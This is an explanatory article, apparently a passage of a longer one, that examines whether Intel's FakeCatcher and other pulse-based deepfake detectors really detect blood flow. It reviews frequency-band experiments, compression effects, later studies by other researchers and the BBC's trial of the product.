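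The method reached 94.03% accuracy on FakeAVCeleb, in a test with three generators. Accuracy by skin tone and gender, using the dataset's own labels, ranged from 84.21% for Asian women to 97.44% for American men. Demir and Çiftçi suspect that generators reproduce some faces less faithfully than others. But the two percentages fit 32 correct out of 38 videos and 38 out of 39, and with groups that small, chance could account for much of the difference.

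## Does the detector read a heartbeat, and does it work on other people's videos?

FakeCatcher could achieve high accuracy without recognising a heartbeat, because the colour traces contain much besides the pulse. Ciftci and colleagues provided the first evidence themselves by testing which frequencies in the traces separate real videos from fakes.

### Frequencies above any human pulse

They repeated the pairwise test on the whole of FaceForensics with 300-frame segments, keeping one band of frequencies at a time:

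| Band (cycles per second) | In beats per minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1.05 | Below 63 | 80.58% |
| 1.05–3.04 | 63–182 | 88.51% |
| 3.04–4.68 | 182–281 | 88.21% |
| 4.68–15 | 281–900 | 94.92% |
| 0–15 | All | 95.15% |

The band that covers most human heart rates did worse than the top band, which lies above any human pulse. Adding all the lower frequencies to the top band improved the result by only 0.23 percentage points, or about three of the 1,320 segments.

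The top band is five times as wide as the pulse band, so it contained more information. The band from 3.04 to 4.68 cycles per second is a fairer comparison because it is narrower than the pulse band. It lies above the heart rate of almost anyone sitting in front of a camera, yet it did practically as well. A pulse also produces weaker ripples at multiples of its own rate, and for a heart beating 72 times a minute, the fourth multiple is 4.8 cycles per second, which falls in the top band. These ripples are probably too faint to explain why the top band did best. Errors from the generator are a more likely cause, and compression may contribute too, since the false ripple that Zhao and colleagues found in x264 video, at around 7.5 cycles per second, is also in that band.

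Ciftci and colleagues report that they kept all the frequencies because they found no single band in which the generator's noise was concentrated. That is a sensible way to build a detector, but it weakens the explanation that the detector recognizes real videos by their blood flow.

The researchers did not run FakeCatcher on whole frames because, they said, the background contains no biological signal. That would have made the background a good control, since a detector that worked there could not be reading a pulse. The frequency test also used the pairwise method, so it does not show which frequencies the later neural network relied on.

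### Segments too short to measure a heart rate

The source-detection results point the same way. At 30 frames per second, a power spectrum calculated from N frames can separate two rhythms only if they differ by about 30/N cycles per second. Ciftci and colleagues tried four segment lengths:

| Frames | Duration | Smallest difference resolved | Correct source named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.1 seconds | 28 beats per minute | 93.39% |
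| 128 | 4.3 seconds | 14 beats per minute | 84.93% |
| 256 | 8.5 seconds | 7 beats per minute | 85.97% |
| 512 | 17.1 seconds | 3.5 beats per minute | 73.75% |

With 64 frames, the spectrum has points at roughly 56, 84 and 113 beats per minute, too far apart to tell a heart rate of 65 from one of 75. Yet the detector got its best results at this length. Measuring a pulse calls for a longer window. When Seibold and colleagues lengthened theirs from five seconds to ten, the spread of their heart-rate errors fell from 4.15 beats per minute to 1.39.

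As with FakeCatcher, longer segments include more noise, and they leave fewer examples to train on. The result makes it unlikely that the network identifies generators by measuring heart rates, but the pulse could still contribute, because even a short segment can show whether different patches of skin change colour together.

### How compression changes the answer

In *On Using rPPG Signals for DeepFake Detection*, D'Amelio, Lanzarotti and colleagues (2023) tested the role of the pulse in detection, using videos for which they knew the true heart rate. They took uncompressed webcam recordings of eight people, each wearing a pulse sensor, and swapped every face with every other. They made low-quality fakes by stopping the face-swap program's training early and high-quality fakes by letting it finish. They then made a heavily compressed copy of every video.

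They first compared the strength of the signal around the true heart rate and twice that rate with the strength of the rest of the signal. In uncompressed videos, the pulse stood out much more clearly in real faces than in fakes, though some of the original pulse survived the face swap, especially in the better fakes. After heavy compression, the pulse was weak in both, and the difference was no longer significant.

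D'Amelio and colleagues then trained a detector that, like FakeCatcher's early classifier, measures how irregular each patch's signal is and how well the patches agree. On uncompressed videos, the detector did better when they removed the pulse band, from 0.75 to 4 cycles per second, than when they kept only that band. On heavily compressed videos, it generally did better with only the pulse band. They suggest that face swapping leaves errors outside the pulse band, and that compression smooths away those errors but preserves the band itself.

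This complicates the argument that the detector doesn't read a heartbeat, because much of the video online is heavily compressed. But head movements and slow changes in light can occur at the same frequencies as a pulse. The detector may have used one of those instead, since the pulse signals were similarly weak in compressed real videos and compressed fakes. The study also covered only eight people, one face-swap program and one detector.

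### Deepfakes that have a pulse

Seibold and colleagues tested whether deepfakes carry a valid heart rate. They filmed 12 people talking and reading in a studio under even light, and recorded their heartbeats with an electrocardiogram. They trained a separate autoencoder for each pair of people and used these to swap faces, making 858 fakes from 156 original videos. They made another 32 fakes with DeepFaceLive, a free program that swaps faces in real time.

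To measure the pulse, they aligned every frame to a standard face, averaged the skin colour over the whole face and applied a pulse formula similar in purpose to C-PPG. They kept only 0.7 to 3 cycles per second and subtracted the spectrum of the background, so that flicker or compression noise affecting the whole picture would not pass for a heartbeat. They compared the results with the sensor readings and with the heart rate in each driver video:

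| Videos | Average error (beats per minute) | Median correlation with driver's heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.80 | – |
| Autoencoder fakes | 1.85 | 0.55 |
| DeepFaceLive fakes | 3.24 | 0.89 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two heart rates rose and fell in perfect proportion. The autoencoder fakes therefore gave almost as accurate a heart rate as the real videos did, but the heart rate was that of the person in the driver video. The programs that made these fakes replicated the pulse signal by carrying over colour changes from the driver, though nobody had designed them to do so. In ITPro's *How Intel's FakeCatcher hopes to eradicate real-time deepfakes*, Demir called the signal "almost impossible to replicate". Ciftci and colleagues had foreseen that generators might one day preserve pulse signals, but thought this would take deliberate effort.

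The evidence is weaker for older videos. In fakes from FaceForensics++, the correlation with the driver ranged from −0.23 to 0.91, the signals were very noisy, and some heart rates were implausible. Seibold and colleagues also found plausible heart rates in most of the fakes they examined from KoDF, a large Korean collection, but they had no sensor readings to check them against and could not identify the exact driver videos. So most of the fakes Ciftci and colleagues used to test FakeCatcher may well have lacked a clean pulse.

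The study by Seibold and colleagues refutes the claim that deepfakes carry no valid pulse. The pulse was fainter in the fakes, with a signal-to-noise ratio of −3.35 decibels against −1.97 in the originals. The study did not test FakeCatcher, which compares signals from different parts of the face, whereas Seibold and colleagues averaged the face into one signal.

Seibold and colleagues recommend looking at local blood flow. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a network on maps of the pulse signal across the face, and it reached an AUROC of 0.874. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real video, so guessing gives 0.5. The original hypothesis that fakes lack spatial coherence could therefore still be right, though 0.874 is well below the accuracy that FakeCatcher's makers reported on older fakes.

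### Fakes made from a photograph

A face swap can retain a pulse from the real video it starts from. A talking-face generator starts with only a photograph and a speech recording, so it has no pulse to copy, and a pulse-based detector should have its best chance of catching the fake. Harraq and Aldwairi (2026) tested this in *PulseGuard* on seven such generators from Celeb-DF++. They extracted a pulse waveform with RhythmFormer, a network trained to measure heart rates, and gave only that waveform to a small classifier. None of the people in the test videos appeared in the training set.

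The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.826 overall, but scores for individual generators ranged from 0.617 to 0.937. When Harraq and Aldwairi left one generator out of training and tested on its fakes, the AUROC averaged 0.754. They also reran DeepFakesON-Phys, an earlier pulse-based detector whose makers had reported 0.999 on the face swaps in Celeb-DF. It scored 0.576 on the talking-face fakes, little better than guessing.

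The first version of *Physiological Signals as a Forensic Modality for Talking-Face Deepfake Detection* attributed the differences between generators to physiology. The revised version drops that claim and leaves open whether the useful part of the signal comes from the heart.

In November 2026, the same two researchers reported in *Pulse or Provenance?* that it mostly does not. They took the first 160 frames of every video, real or fake, and classified a single colour trace from each. One of their traces uses the same chrominance formula as FakeCatcher's C-PPG. It gave these AUROC scores:

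| Type of fake | Face | Background | Face, 0.7–4 cycles per second | Face, 4–12 cycles per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph animated by speech | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.943 | 0.992 |
| Photograph animated by another video | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.809 | 0.996 |
| Face swaps in Celeb-DF++ | 0.888 | 0.720 | 0.547 | 0.798 |
| FaceForensics++ | 0.694 | 0.537 | 0.500 | 0.637 |

For fakes made from a photograph, the background worked as well as the face, even though it has no blood in it. RhythmFormer measures a pulse better than the simple formula does, but it was worse at catching the talking-face fakes, scoring 0.869 against the formula's 0.998. Higher frequencies worked better than the pulse band for every type of fake, as they had in Ciftci and colleagues' own test six years earlier. Shuffling the frames brought every score close to 0.5, so the classifiers were using changes over time rather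 than a fixed tint in the picture. When Harraq and Aldwairi edited the traces, the verdicts depended on fast flicker between frames, and an artificial pulse made almost no difference.

To find where the flicker came from, Harraq and Aldwairi remade 199 real videos. When they animated a face from a video's first frame, the copy could be distinguished from the original with an AUROC between 0.767 and 0.931, depending on the generator and how much of the picture it produced. When they rebuilt each frame from itself, the AUROC was only 0.582. They suggest that a generator working from a photograph makes small colour errors in each frame, without keeping those errors consistent from one frame to the next.

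Their classifiers also did badly on real videos from elsewhere. After training on the talking-face fakes and real videos in Celeb-DF++, the chrominance classifier labelled 99.1% of the real videos in FaceForensics++ as fake. It mislabelled only 1% of a separate set of real YouTube videos, which the makers of Celeb-DF had collected in the same way as their other real footage. The classifier had largely learned to recognise where a video came from. Detectors that don't rely on pulse signals can have the same weakness, and one built on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, mislabelled 86% of the real FaceForensics++ videos.

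These findings apply to FakeCatcher only indirectly. Harraq and Aldwairi classified one trace per region, while FakeCatcher compares 32 patches of skin and their power spectra. That extra information may be why FakeCatcher scores so much higher on FaceForensics++ than the 0.694 achieved with a single trace. FakeCatcher also can't have been labelling nearly every unfamiliar real video as fake, because after training on FaceForensics++ or Celeb-DF it scored above 80% on the Deep Fakes Dataset, half of which is real. But Ciftci and colleagues never ran the background test, which remains the most obvious experiment to do.

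The choice of segments can also distort such results. When Harraq and Aldwairi took segments from throughout the real videos but only from the opening of each fake, the score on FaceForensics++ rose from 0.694 to 0.901. Their own *PulseGuard* had sampled its videos this way. All of these tests used fakes that start from a photograph or video of a real person, so they provide little evidence about video generated entirely from a written description.

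### Intel's product and the BBC's trial

Intel launched FakeCatcher as a product in November 2022, advertising 96% accuracy and results "in milliseconds". Intel named no dataset or test in the announcement, but the accuracy figure matches the paper's result on FaceForensics. The milliseconds must refer to computing time, since Demir told ITPro that the system analyses 64 or 128 frames at a time, which take two to four seconds to film.

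Demir also described the system's limits. Accuracy drops on compressed videos if the training set contains only uncompressed ones, but recovers when the training set includes both. Constantly changing light remains a problem because it makes the skin's colour hard to measure.

The BBC tried the product in 2023 and described the trial in *Intel's deepfake detector tested on real and fake videos*. Its reporters used about a dozen clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden, some real and some faked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The system caught all the fakes except one, but it also labeled several real videos as fake. The BBC noted that blood flow is harder to detect in pixelated video.

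A dozen clips are too few to estimate an error rate, but the pattern matches the published results, in which FakeCatcher was better at catching fakes than at recognizing real videos. Most of the fakes were real videos in which only the mouth and voice had been changed. FakeCatcher's network measures the middle of the face, where such a fake may leave the image and the real pulse largely intact. The system may therefore have detected these fakes from something other than a missing heartbeat, or it may have tended to label these clips fake, which would also explain the false alarms.

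Demir replied that declaring a video fake is different from warning that it may be fake, and the BBC took this to mean that the system is deliberately cautious. That caution would not help a politician if a platform automatically removed their genuine video.

Intel also told the BBC that the system scored 91% in a "wild" test on 140 fake videos and their real counterparts. The test set sounds like the Deep Fakes Dataset, on which FakeCatcher scored 91.07%. If so, 140 is roughly the total number of videos, not the number of fakes.

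The product also analyses eye movements. *Where Do Deep Fakes Look?* (2021), by Demir and Çiftçi, describes a detector that traces a line from each pupil in the direction of its gaze. In a real face the two lines should nearly meet at the point the person is looking at, while in a fake they may miss each other. The detector also measures the size and colour of the irises and pupils, compares the two eyes, and checks how steady the measurements are over time.

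Detection from the eyes alone was 92.48% accurate on FaceForensics++, 88.35% on Celeb-DF and 80.0% on the Deep Fakes Dataset, less accurate in each case than detection from FakeCatcher's pulse signals. However, gaze does not depend on the colour of the skin, so it could help where make-up or poor light hides the pulse. Intel's *Certified Human*, a product page, mentions gaze-based detection but still advertises 96% accuracy, the figure the pulse method reached on its own in 2020.

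Matt Groh, a deepfake researcher at Northwestern University, told the BBC that he did not doubt Intel's figures but questioned their relevance to the real world, and that he wanted to evaluate such systems independently. No independent test of FakeCatcher appears to have been published. D'Amelio, Seibold, Harraq and their colleagues all used their own detectors, and the only published pulse-based system that Harraq and Aldwairi could run was DeepFakesON-Phys. It is unclear whether Intel still develops or sells FakeCatcher.
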